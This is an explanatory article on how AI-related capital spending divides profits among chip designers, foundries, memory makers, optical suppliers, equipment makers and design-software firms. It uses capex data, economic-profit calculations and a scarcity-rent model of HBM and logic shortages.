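# How AI capital spending divides profit among makers of logic, memory, optical chips, equipment and design software

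## The AI chip supply chain and how its profits are measured

The AI chip supply chain consists of the companies that design, manufacture, package and connect the chips in AI data centres, and the firms that sell those companies machines and software. Its biggest customers are cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which run very large data centres and either rent out the computing or use it themselves. AI laboratories such as Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud providers, so when a laboratory needs more, it is usually a cloud provider that orders the chips.

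Companies in the AI chip supply chain need very different amounts of capital. Nvidia, which designs the best-known AI chips, owns no chip factories, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, has to build factories costing tens of billions of dollars before it can sell anything from them. A fair comparison of their profits has to account for that difference. It also has to avoid counting the same revenue more than once, because companies in the chain sell the same chip to one another.

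### What the cloud providers spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers, factories and machines. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the combined third-quarter capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet at just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined guidance (what they have told investors to expect) for all of 2026 is $720–740 billion.

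| Company | 2025 | 2026, guidance in January | 2026, guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91–93 billion (forecast) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $70–72 billion (forecast) | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $35 billion in July–September alone | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

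The 2025 column mixes actual spending with forecasts. Amazon's figure, from D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, is what the company spent. The Alphabet range, from Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and the Meta range, from KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025), are the companies' forecasts, made with two months of the year left. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its annual figures don't match calendar years. The growth rates in Fitzgerald's tally imply that it spent about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2025, compared with the $45.2 billion that Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, gives for the same quarter of 2026. On these numbers, Amazon's capex is rising by about 70% this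 year, while Alphabet's and Meta's are roughly doubling.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", but neither has given a dollar figure. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down, though that is one commentator's extrapolation. The four companies' free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) fell by 70% in a year, to about $62 billion over the latest twelve months, and in the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. To increase capex by a quarter of a trillion dollars, they would need either much faster growth in cash from customers or a lot of borrowing.

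Part of the money goes to buildings and power supply. Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure was about 65% servers and networking equipment and 35% data centres. Its July guidance, as summarised by S&P Global (2026), was about 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking. Networking is grouped with servers in the first split and with data centres in the second, so the difference is not evidence of a shift towards servers. Microsoft spent about $34 billion, roughly three quarters of its capex for the quarter, on short-lived assets, mainly processors and accelerators, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That sum included higher prices for memory and storage, so some of the growth in spending bought no additional equipment.

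If all four companies put between 60% and 75% of their capex into servers and related equipment, they would spend between $430 billion and $555 billion on it in 2026. The assumption is shaky for Amazon, whose capex also covers robots and satellites. Only part of that spending would go to semiconductors, since servers also contain power supplies, cooling equipment and metal parts.

Capex is an imperfect measure of chip demand for other reasons too. Alphabet has begun to sell systems built around its own AI chip, the TPU, and it counts the parts it buys for them as inventory, not capex. Meta is investing only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease. Sources can differ on capex for the same quarter. Fitzgerald gives Amazon's third-quarter figure as $78.7 billion, including finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like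 purchases), while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of Amazon's call with investors, gives $75.9 billion. Capex also leaves out future purchase commitments. Alphabet reported $924 billion of these at the end of September, more than four times its capex for the year, though they run over several years and include energy.

Buyers and suppliers of AI hardware record the same purchase over different periods. Alphabet generally spreads the cost of a server over six years, so a rack that costs $6 million reduces Alphabet's profit by $1 million a year. The supplier records the whole sale at delivery. In a boom, chip companies' profits therefore rise well before their customers' profits reflect the full cost.

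### Where the dollar goes

When a cloud provider such as Microsoft spends a dollar on AI servers, the money usually goes first to a server maker, such as Foxconn or Quanta of Taiwan or Dell of the United States. The server maker buys processors, memory, circuit boards and cooling equipment, assembles them into racks and sells the racks to the cloud provider. It pays most of the dollar to its suppliers, because the parts cost far more than the assembly.

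The largest share of profit goes to the designer of the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculation and sold packaged with its own memory. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar kind. At the centre of an accelerator is a logic chip, which computes, whereas a memory chip stores data. Nvidia is a fabless company, meaning that it designs chips and pays another company to manufacture them. An integrated device manufacturer does both. Some cloud providers have also become captive designers, which design chips for their own use. Google has the TPU and Amazon has Trainium. They still need a factory to make the chips, but they avoid paying an outside designer's full profit margin.

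A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC is by far the largest. It builds many copies of a chip on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and typically charges by the wafer. The number of usable chips per wafer depends on the size of the chip and on the yield, the share of chips that work. Each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, has a name such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres. Those lengths no longer correspond to any particular feature on the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and a more expensive wafer. The consultancy McKinsey's *Hiding in plain sight* attributes the extra cost to additional mask layers (a mask is the stencil for one layer of the pattern) and to the greater precision needed in each layer.

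To make an AI accelerator, manufacturers join logic and memory chips in one package, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's process for this is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the logic chip and its memory side by side on a thin, densely wired layer, so data travels only millimetres between them.

That memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers, with several chips stacked vertically so that the stack can send data to an accelerator over many connections at once. Conventional DRAM means every other kind, including the memory in phones, laptops and ordinary servers. (NAND flash, which keeps files when the power is off, is not DRAM.) HBM takes up more wafer area per bit, so a maker that produces more of it from the same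 wafers produces less conventional DRAM. The trade ratio is the number of bits of conventional DRAM a maker gives up to produce one bit of HBM. At a trade ratio of three, producing a billion more bits of HBM means producing three billion fewer bits of conventional DRAM.

Memory has a contract price, which a maker and a large customer negotiate for regular deliveries, and a spot price, which buyers pay for memory they want immediately. Some customers sign long-term agreements, which are supply contracts that last several years and fix volumes and often a price range.

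Accelerators also have to exchange data with one another, and beyond a few metres the signals mostly travel as light through glass fibre. Optical suppliers such as Lumentum and Coherent make lasers and other optical chips, as well as transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Cloud providers buy some of these parts directly and makers of network equipment buy others, so part of the money spent on them never passes through an accelerator designer.

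Equipment makers earn money from AI spending indirectly, because they sell to foundries and memory makers. The leading suppliers of wafer fabrication equipment, the machinery that makes chips on silicon wafers, are ASML of the Netherlands, Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. An order for more servers raises ASML's sales only if a chipmaker such as TSMC or Samsung spends its own capex to add capacity. Design software companies earn their money before a chip is made. Chip designers pay Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens for programs to lay out a chip and check it, and many also license ready-made pieces of design, such as processor cores from the British company Arm. Google and Amazon need these products for their own chips, just as Nvidia does.

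### Counting the same chip twice

The combined revenues of these companies far exceed what the cloud providers spent, because each company's revenue includes money it passes on to its suppliers. In an example with invented prices, a memory maker sells Nvidia the HBM for one accelerator for $3,000, and TSMC charges Nvidia $2,000 for the logic chip and packaging. Nvidia sells the finished accelerator to a server maker for $30,000, and the cloud provider pays $36,000 for that accelerator's share of a server.

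The four revenues add up to $71,000, although only $36,000 came from outside the chain. The HBM is counted three times, in the revenues of the memory maker, Nvidia and the server maker. To correct for this double counting, we subtract from each company's revenue what it paid the others. That leaves $3,000 for the memory maker, $2,000 for TSMC, $25,000 for Nvidia and $6,000 for the server maker, which add up to $36,000.

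Resold memory also distorts Nvidia's own revenue growth and gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. Suppose the price of the HBM in each accelerator doubles from $3,000 to $6,000, and Nvidia raises its own price by the same $3,000. Its revenue per accelerator rises by 10% and its gross margin falls from 83% to 76%, but it still makes $25,000 on each accelerator.

Analysts disagree about whether to assign the value of HBM to fabless companies or to memory makers. According to McKinsey, the usual estimates credit a fabless company with the logic and packaging and the memory makers with the HBM. McKinsey instead assigns the full value of a CoWoS package, including the HBM, to the fabless company. Either choice is defensible, but adding memory makers' reported sales to a fabless total calculated McKinsey's way counts the HBM twice unless it is deducted first.

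Revenue figures can also miss chips. McKinsey valued the 2024 semiconductor market at $775 billion, against $630–680 billion in other estimates, partly because it counted chips that companies design for their own use rather than sell. Captive designers accounted for $25 billion of McKinsey's total, and makers of phones and other devices that design their own chips accounted for another $52 billion. McKinsey bases the captive designers' figure on their spending on research, production and administration, while for device makers it adds the gross margin that an outside supplier would have earned. A cloud provider that replaced Nvidia's chips with equally good chips of its own would therefore probably make the market look smaller, with no loss of computing. 鲍 reports that Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud in late 2027, and sales-based estimates would then start to include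 it.

Double counting can also occur at the top of the chain. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033. Microsoft needs servers to supply that computing, so a total for "AI spending" that includes both Anthropic's payments and Microsoft's capex counts many of those servers twice.

Adding up companies' profits is safer than adding up their revenues. Nvidia already subtracts the price it pays for HBM, including the memory maker's profit, as a cost, so adding the two companies' profits doesn't count anything twice.

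### Economic profit

The most common yardstick of profitability is the operating margin, the share of revenue left after all operating costs, research and sales included. It takes no account of how much money a company had to tie up in order to earn that revenue. Economic profit does:

**economic profit = after-tax operating profit − (invested capital × cost of capital)**

Invested capital is the money a company has tied up in factories, machines, stocks of parts and bills that customers haven't yet paid, less what it owes its suppliers. The cost of capital is the yearly return that shareholders and lenders could expect from other investments of similar risk. A company with zero economic profit may look healthy in its published accounts, but it earns its investors only what they could have earned elsewhere.

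Two hypothetical companies have equal revenue, a 20% tax rate and a 10% cost of capital. One makes chips in its own factories, and the other only designs them.

| | Manufacturer | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating margin | 40% | 25% |
| Operating profit after tax | $3.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Invested capital | $25 billion | $4 billion |
| Charge for capital at 10% | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
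| **Economic profit** | **$0.7 billion** | **$1.6 billion** |

The manufacturer has a much higher margin than the designer but earns less than half as much economic profit. Each dollar invested in its factories returns 12.8 cents a year, and investors require 10 cents of that. A dollar invested in the designer's business returns 50 cents a year.

Economic profit depends on the assumed cost of capital, especially for companies with a lot of capital. Raising that cost from 10% to 12% cuts the manufacturer's economic profit from $0.7 billion to $0.2 billion but barely changes the designer's. Economic profit also depends on whether the analyst counts goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the book value of its assets, as invested capital. Including goodwill shows whether the buyer's shareholders got a return on everything they paid, while leaving it out gives a better view of how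 profitable the underlying business is. In McKinsey's *What's next for semiconductor profits and value creation?*, the microprocessor makers' combined economic profit for 2013 to 2017 is $39.7 billion without goodwill and $28.3 billion with it.

A change in prices can quickly reverse the ranking of the two invented companies. If the manufacturer's prices rise by 20% and its costs stay the same, its economic profit climbs to $2.3 billion, well above the designer's. If neither the manufacturer nor its competitors can build new factories for two or three years, the high price can last that long. The extra income is then a scarcity rent, which is income a supplier earns only because nobody can expand output quickly. If prices instead fall 10% from their original level, the manufacturer makes an economic loss of $0.1 billion. In the memory industry, price normalisation means the return of prices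 to a level at which makers earn roughly their cost of capital. For this manufacturer, that level is about 9% below the original price, and its operating margin there would still be 34%.

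## How economic profit is divided among the segments

### The industry since 2000

In the 2000s the semiconductor industry barely earned more than its cost of capital. McKinsey's *Silicon squeeze* puts the industry's economic profit (after-tax operating profit minus a charge for invested capital) at $38 billion for the decade. Intel earned most of that, and the other companies made little or lost money by this measure. In the 2010s smartphones widened the market, more companies outsourced manufacturing to foundries, and economic profit rose to $450 billion.

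| Period | Economic profit | Average per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–09 | $38 billion | $4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2010–19 | $450 billion | $45 billion | 8.0% |
| 2020–24 | $465–473 billion | $93–95 billion | 9.6% |

The last row shows a range because McKinsey's text gives $473 billion and its chart gives $465 billion. The shares of revenue imply that the industry sold about $290 billion a year in the first decade and $970 billion a year in 2020–24. Revenue rose a little more than threefold while yearly economic profit rose about 24-fold, so most of the gain came from earning more economic profit on each dollar of revenue. Some of the recent total reflects unusually high profits during the pandemic chip shortage.

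McKinsey's sample included about 410 companies for 2000 to 2019, about 310 for 2020 and 2021, and about 300 for 2022 to 2024. It calculated each company's capital charge by multiplying the previous year's invested capital, including goodwill, by the company's weighted average cost of capital. This is the average return that shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much each has invested. The shrinking sample makes comparisons between periods rough, but it could hardly explain a 24-fold rise.

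The semiconductor industry ranked third among about 30 industries by economic profit in 2020–24. For the early 2000s, McKinsey's *Silicon squeeze* ranks it 15th, while the firm's later study, *The next era of semiconductor value creation*, ranks it 12th. The later study also extends the series to 2025 and finds a roughly 40-fold increase in economic profit since the early 2000s.

### Concentration in 2024

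Very little of this money went to the typical chip company. McKinsey sorts about 300 companies by economic profit into a top 5% (about 15 companies), a middle 90% (about 270) and a bottom 5% (about 15). In 2024 the top group earned $147 billion, the middle group earned $5 billion in total, and the bottom group lost $37 billion. The industry's economic profit was therefore about $115 billion.

Elsewhere in the same article, McKinsey gives the top group's 2024 total as $159 billion, up from $121 billion in 2023, and doesn't explain the $12 billion gap between its two 2024 totals. That gap is more than twice what the middle group earned. McKinsey also puts the bottom group's losses at $45–70 billion a year for 2023 and 2024 in one passage and at $37 billion for 2024 in another. Still, on either total for the top group, the top 15 or so companies earned nearly all the economic profit.

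The middle group did well during the pandemic shortage, but its average economic profit fell from $130 million per company in 2021 to about $17 million in 2024, below its pre-pandemic level. Industry sales show a similar split. By November 2024, they were about 10% above their May 2022 peak with Nvidia included and about 10% below it without Nvidia.

The method produces some of the concentration, because it sorts companies by economic profit and then adds up the economic profit in each group. It also favours large companies. At a 10% cost of capital, an optical or design-software company that earned a 40% return on $5 billion of capital would have an economic profit of $1.5 billion a year, compared with an average of about $10 billion for companies in the top group. McKinsey's ranking shows where most of the economic profit goes, but a small segment can be very profitable without appearing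 near the top.

McKinsey names two chip designers (Nvidia and Broadcom), a foundry (TSMC) and an equipment maker (ASML) as the leaders of the top group. All four supply the AI build-out. According to the later study, integrated device manufacturers, which both design and make chips, created the most value for many years but have since grown more slowly than fabless companies and captive designers. Neither list of winners gives memory makers a prominent place, which is badly out of date two years later.

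### The latest quarter

Four companies with recent results represent three segments: Nvidia and Broadcom for accelerator design, TSMC for foundries and SK hynix for memory.

| Company | Quarter ended (2026) | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Invested capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 25 October | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 66.9% | $112 billion |
| SK hynix | 30 September | $78.8 billion | $62.8 billion | 79.7% | at most $132 billion |
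| TSMC | 30 September | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 58.7% | $100–200 billion (assumed) |
| Broadcom | 2 August | $29.6 billion | $16.0 billion | 53.9% | $135 billion |

The revenue and profit figures come from Nvidia's November results, Broadcom (2026), Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026), and 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, a report on TSMC by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Broadcom's quarter ended almost three months before Nvidia's, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison because the market is growing so fast. Broadcom expected revenue of $34.8 billion in the following quarter. It also gets 30% of its revenue from software rather than chips.

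Invested capital here means shareholders' equity plus debt, minus cash and financial investments. Nvidia's figure comes from the July balance sheet in its August 2026 results, and Broadcom's comes from its quarter-end balance sheet.

The SK hynix figure is an upper limit because it includes assets that suppliers and the tax authorities in effect finance. The data service SEC-API (2026), in *SK hynix*, gives total assets of $229 billion at the end of June, including $56 billion of long-term investments. At the exchange rate in the company's share prospectus, those are about 349 trillion won and 85 trillion won. StorageNewsletter (2026) puts the company's cash at 88 trillion won. Subtracting the cash and investments from total assets leaves 176 trillion won, or $132 billion at Nam's exchange rate.

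The range for TSMC is a deliberately wide assumption. Its upper end is about three times TSMC's planned capital spending this year, a record $64 billion.

Nvidia has no chip factories, and only $14 billion of its $112 billion of invested capital was property and equipment. Customers owed it $63 billion, and it held $32 billion of inventory. Fast growth alone raised its invested capital from about $81 billion in January to $112 billion six months later, mostly through unpaid customer bills.

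With a 20% tax rate for all four companies, economic profit for the quarter comes out as follows at three yearly costs of capital.

| Company | At 8% | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $59.8 billion | $59.2 billion | $57.8 billion |
| SK hynix (at least) | $47.6 billion | $46.9 billion | $45.3 billion |
| TSMC | $17.9–19.9 billion | $16.9–19.4 billion | $14.4–18.2 billion |
| Broadcom | $10.1 billion | $9.4 billion | $7.7 billion |

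The ranking is the same in every column. Profits are so large relative to capital that nearly doubling the cost of capital reduces Nvidia's economic profit by only about 3%. Broadcom's falls by about a quarter, but the cost of capital would have to exceed 50% before Broadcom caught up with TSMC. Tax matters slightly more. Nvidia expects to pay 16–18% this year, and a 17% rate would add $2.3 billion to its economic profit. If SK hynix paid 27%, its economic profit would fall by $4.4 billion.

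One could also argue that Nvidia's capital should include its stakes in other companies, worth $94 billion in July, if it needs them to win orders. Including them would reduce its economic profit by another $2.3 billion at a 10% cost of capital, but Nvidia would still rank first.

Goodwill makes more difference, at least for Broadcom, whose balance sheet carries $98 billion of goodwill and $26 billion of other intangible assets, largely from buying companies such as the software maker VMware. Leaving both out reduces its invested capital from $135 billion to $11 billion. It also means adding back the $2 billion that Broadcom deducted from the quarter's profit for the gradual write-down of what it had bought. With both changes, its economic profit at 10% rises from $9.4 billion to $14.1 billion.

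Broadcom also publishes an adjusted operating profit of $20.1 billion, a 68% margin. That figure excludes another $2 billion for shares and options granted to employees, which is a real cost to shareholders. Nvidia stopped excluding this cost from its adjusted figures this year, so comparing the two companies' adjusted margins would overstate Broadcom's profitability relative to Nvidia's.

The four companies earned roughly $133 billion of economic profit in one quarter, at a 10% cost of capital. McKinsey's top group of about 15 companies earned $147–159 billion in all of 2024. McKinsey's tax rates and costs of capital will differ from those used here, but not by enough to change the comparison. Nvidia and SK hynix earned about four fifths of the $133 billion. The memory segment's total must be larger than SK hynix's, because Samsung and Micron also sell memory in the same shortage.

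### SK hynix against TSMC

SK hynix and TSMC both run enormously expensive factories, and both supply parts for Nvidia's accelerators. For July to September, with the same 20% tax and 10% cost of capital, their results compare like this:

| | SK hynix | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $78.8 billion | $46.7 billion |
| Operating costs | $16.0 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Operating profit | $62.8 billion | $27.4 billion |
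| Tax at 20% | $12.6 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Charge for capital | $3.3 billion | $2.5–5.0 billion |
| **Economic profit** | **$46.9 billion** | **$16.9–19.4 billion** |

TSMC had higher operating costs than SK hynix and sold $32 billion less. SK hynix had $4.90 of sales for each dollar of operating costs, compared with $2.40 at TSMC. The charge for capital explains almost none of the gap in economic profit. Even if TSMC's factories had cost nothing, its economic profit would have been less than half of SK hynix's.

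The gap between SK hynix's and TSMC's operating profits depends on the exchange rate. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won in the quarter on revenue of 104.6 trillion won. Nam converts that profit to $62.8 billion, which implies a rate of about 1,327 won to the dollar. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), part of its filing for a US share sale, used a late-June rate of 1,533 won. At SEC-API's rate of 1,523.5 won, the profit would be $54.7 billion, which is twice TSMC's instead of 2.3 times. The exchange rate doesn't affect SK hynix's 80% operating margin.

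SK hynix got to 80% mostly through higher prices. Its revenue rose by 224%, from 24.45 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025 to 79.32 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, according to income statements on Google's page about the company. The cost of the goods it sold rose by only 28%. If each unit cost the same to make throughout, SK hynix sold 28% more units and its average price rose by about 150%. These estimates are approximate because volume grew by more than 28% if units became cheaper to make, and a shift towards more expensive products would raise the average price even if no individual price changed.

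When prices rise and costs barely move, nearly all the extra revenue becomes profit. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix's quarterly revenue rose by 80 trillion won and its operating profit by 72 trillion won, about 90% of the extra revenue. The equivalent share was 71% at Nvidia and 74% at Broadcom.

If SK hynix sold the same quantity at the same cost, a 51% price cut would lower its operating margin to TSMC's 58.7%, and a cut of about 74% would eliminate its economic profit. A cut of 45–52% would eliminate TSMC's economic profit, depending on how much capital it has. SK hynix can therefore absorb a larger price cut. Whether it is the safer business depends on how far each company's prices are likely to fall, and memory prices have fallen much further in the past.

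### Profits over a full memory cycle

One quarter is a poor guide to what a memory maker earns over time. The table gives SK hynix's results for the same quarter in seven consecutive years.

| Third quarter | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit (trillion won) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 16% |
| 2021 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 35% |
| 2022 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 15% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | −1.8 | −20% |
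| 2024 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 40% |
| 2025 | 24.5 | 11.4 | 47% |
| 2026 | 104.6 | 83.3 | 80% |

Most of the early figures come from the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy. *SK Hynix, 3Q Operating Profit 1.2997 Trillion KRW* (Lee) covers 2020, *SK Hynix Reports Q3 Operating Profit of 4.1718 Trillion KRW* (Gong) gives the 2021 profit, and *SK Hynix, 3Q Operating Profit Down 60.3% YoY* (Lee Jung-yoon) covers 2022. The 2021 revenue is calculated from the 7% fall reported in the 2022 article. For 2023, revenue comes from Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Q3 Revenue 9.0662 Trillion KRW* and the loss from the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*. RTTNews' *SK Hynix Q3 Profit Climbs* covers 2024 and 2025.

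SK hynix's total profit over these seven quarters is 57% of its total revenue, close to TSMC's current margin, but the simple average of the seven quarterly margins is 30%. Most of the difference comes from the 2026 quarter, when SK hynix earned three and a half times as much as in the six earlier quarters combined. Without 2026, total profit is 29% of total revenue. This is probably the fairest single figure for a complete cycle, because it includes two upswings and the losses between them. However, one quarter a year is a small sample and can miss the worst months of a slump.

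A 29% operating margin may not cover the cost of capital for a company with so many factories. From 2020 to 2023, SK hynix's third-quarter operating profit averaged 1.3 trillion won. At that rate, it earned about 4.3 trillion won a year after 20% tax, enough for a 10% return on 43 trillion won of capital. SK hynix probably had more than that tied up. It was smaller then, but it spent about 18 trillion won on capex in the first half of 2026 alone. The assumed cost of capital does matter in this period, because the same profit would support 53 trillion won of capital at 8% but only 36 trillion at 12%.

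Nvidia's profits have been steadier in recent years than those of SK hynix, one of its memory suppliers. Nvidia's operating margin was 62% in the financial year that ended in January 2025 and 60% in the following one. In its weakest recent quarter, the one to April 2025, the margin fell to 49%, partly because of a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chips. The contrast between the two companies was sharpest in 2023, when Nvidia's revenue tripled to $18.1 billion in the quarter to October while SK hynix lost about 20 won for every 100 won of sales.

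TSMC's operating margin fell 1.6 percentage points between the second and third quarters of 2026, mainly because it had just begun volume production of 2-nanometre chips, which initially lowers its margin. Broadcom's margin rose from 37% to 54% in a year, but much of that came from spreading the fixed write-down of its acquisitions over more revenue. Its adjusted margin rose from 66% to 68%.

None of these comparisons includes a fall in AI spending. Nvidia, TSMC and Broadcom have been steadier than SK hynix, but their most important customers were buying more every year, so the comparisons don't show how steady they would be if cloud providers cut back.

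We can use the 29% margin to see how much of SK hynix's present position depends on prices. If it sold the same quantity as in the latest quarter at the same cost, a 71% fall in prices would reduce its margin to 29%. Its operating profit would then be $6.5 billion and its economic profit about $1.9 billion at a 10% cost of capital, moving it from second of the four companies to last, well behind Broadcom. At a 15% cost of capital, its economic profit would be only about $0.3 billion.

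That calculation may be too pessimistic. SK hynix says that long-term agreements with 14 cloud providers cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, and it expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. No earlier upswing in the table came close to this one, and even if prices later collapse, a few more years like 2026 would leave the company with far more economic profit over the cycle than its history suggests. But SK hynix has an interest in predicting a long shortage, and it is investing as if the prediction were right. According to SEC-API, its commitments to future capex rose from $4.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $40.4 billion six months later, and it aims to double its wafer output within five years. Once the new factories are built, its shareholders and lenders will require a return on them whatever the price of memory.

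## Why the scarcest input earns the most

SK hynix's operating margin rose from −20% to 80% between the third quarters of 2023 and 2026, while the margins of Nvidia and TSMC, which supply the same customers, changed much less. The simplest explanation is that nobody can use one part of an accelerator without the others. An accelerator needs a logic chip, memory, a package and, in large data centres, optical links to other accelerators. Each design needs these parts in nearly fixed proportions, and extra logic chips can't make up for missing memory. The scarcest part therefore determines how many systems can be finished.

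### A model with two inputs

Suppose a system needs one unit of logic and one unit of memory. Each unit costs $10 to make, including a normal return on capital, and buyers will pay $100 for the finished system. Factories can make 100 units of logic but only 80 of memory.

Only 80 systems get built, so 20 units of logic have no buyer. Makers with unsold units will undercut any price above $10, so competition brings the price of logic down to $10. Each unit of memory, however, has several would-be buyers. A system builder who can get logic for $10 and sell the system for $100 will pay up to $90 for memory, and anyone who offers less loses it to a higher bidder. The memory makers therefore get the entire $80 surplus that each system yields over its production cost.

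| Memory capacity | Systems built | Logic price | Memory price | Logic makers' surplus | Memory makers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | $10 | $90 | $0 | $6,400 |
| 99 | 99 | $10 | $90 | $0 | $7,920 |
| 120 | 100 | $90 | $10 | $8,000 | $0 |

When memory capacity reaches 120, logic is the scarce part and the whole surplus moves to the logic makers, although neither part has become better or cheaper to make. The surplus is a scarcity rent, and who receives it depends on which capacity is smaller, not on the size of the gap. Memory makers earn the most just before the memory shortage ends. When both capacities are exactly 100 units, the model doesn't determine the split.

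The economist Alfred Marshall gave the general rule in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, using a strike by plasterers as his example. For any given number of houses, the most a builder will pay for plastering each one is the price at which that many will sell, minus the cost of everything else in a house. The rule allows for buyers who value the product differently. Suppose the 80th system is worth $100 to its buyer and each further one is worth $1 less than the last. Each system needs one unit of memory, which costs $10 to make, and $10 of other parts. If memory capacity grows from 80 to 90 units, the price of a system falls to $90, the price of memory falls from $90 to $80, and the memory makers' total surplus falls from $6,400 to $6,300. But a maker that started with 20 units and added all ten of the new ones would raise its own surplus from $1,600 to $2,100, so each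 maker has a reason to expand even when expansion hurts them as a group.

The scarcest part of AI accelerators has changed at least once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each part four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use. In late 2024 and early 2025, these designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and HBM became the scarcest part during 2025. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

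Packaging doesn't seem to have earned the rent that the model predicts, so owning a bottleneck evidently doesn't guarantee a large profit. Packaging's share of component costs fell from 19% at the start of 2024 to 15% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while HBM's rose from 52% to 63%. HBM's share grew partly because newer chips use more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries twice as much as the earlier H200.

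### Bargaining, contracts and rationing

The model assumes many sellers and many buyers. But HBM has only three big sellers, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of HBM consumption rose from about 45% to more than 75% in two years. When one seller faces one buyer, competition can't determine where the price falls between $10 and $90, so they have to negotiate.

The result depends on what each could earn without a deal. If neither has an alternative and they split the $80 evenly, memory sells for $50. If the memory maker could instead earn a surplus of $30 by using the same wafers for conventional DRAM, only $50 would be left to divide, and splitting that evenly would raise the memory price to $65.

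Buyers and memory makers both try to improve their alternatives. Nvidia is establishing a standard form of custom HBM that several memory makers will supply, which should make it easier to switch between them. But it is also tying itself more closely to SK hynix. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reports a $500 billion partnership between Nvidia and SK hynix's parent group. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, and even for the ASML machines in them, which they would have little reason to do if they had good alternatives.

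Contracts delay the movement of the surplus. Suppose the memory makers have promised 60 of their 80 units at $40 and sell the other 20 at $90. Their average price is $52.50, and customers with contracts keep $3,000 that would otherwise go to the makers. If capacity then jumps to 120, the price of uncontracted memory drops to $10 at once, but the 60 contracted units still bring in $40 each until the contracts expire. Some memory contracts signed since the second quarter of 2026 include price ceilings, according to *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. Reported profits can therefore lag behind both the start and the end of a shortage.

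Suppliers may also ration instead of charging what the market would bear. If memory makers keep the price at $40 and choose which customers get the 80 units, those customers collect $50 of rent on each. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *AI Value Capture* that TSMC does something similar with advanced logic. They say it charges less than scarcity would allow, partly to protect long-term relationships, and that its customers' high margins include money it could have charged. But TSMC plans to raise prices by up to 10% in 2027. CNA's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026) links that to higher costs, and Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, quotes a TSMC spokesperson calling it "not opportunistic".

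Memory makers also ration supply, even as their prices rise sharply. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that suppliers' preliminary 2027 plans allocated too little low-power DRAM to Nvidia. Nvidia responded by halving the DRAM in each module of its new Rubin generation so that it could ship more modules.

### When buyers tolerate a higher price

Marshall listed four conditions under which a shortage of one input can raise its price a great deal:

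- The input is essential and has no good substitute at a moderate price.
- Buyers of the finished product will pay much more rather than go without it.
- The input makes up only a small part of the product's cost.
- When output falls, suppliers of the other inputs accept much lower prices, which leaves more money for the scarce one.

John Hicks later expressed all four conditions in one formula. Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers replace one input with another. If the price of the other inputs stays the same, the fourth condition drops out and the formula reduces to:

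**elasticity of demand for the input = (1 − cost share) × elasticity of substitution + cost share × elasticity of demand for the product**

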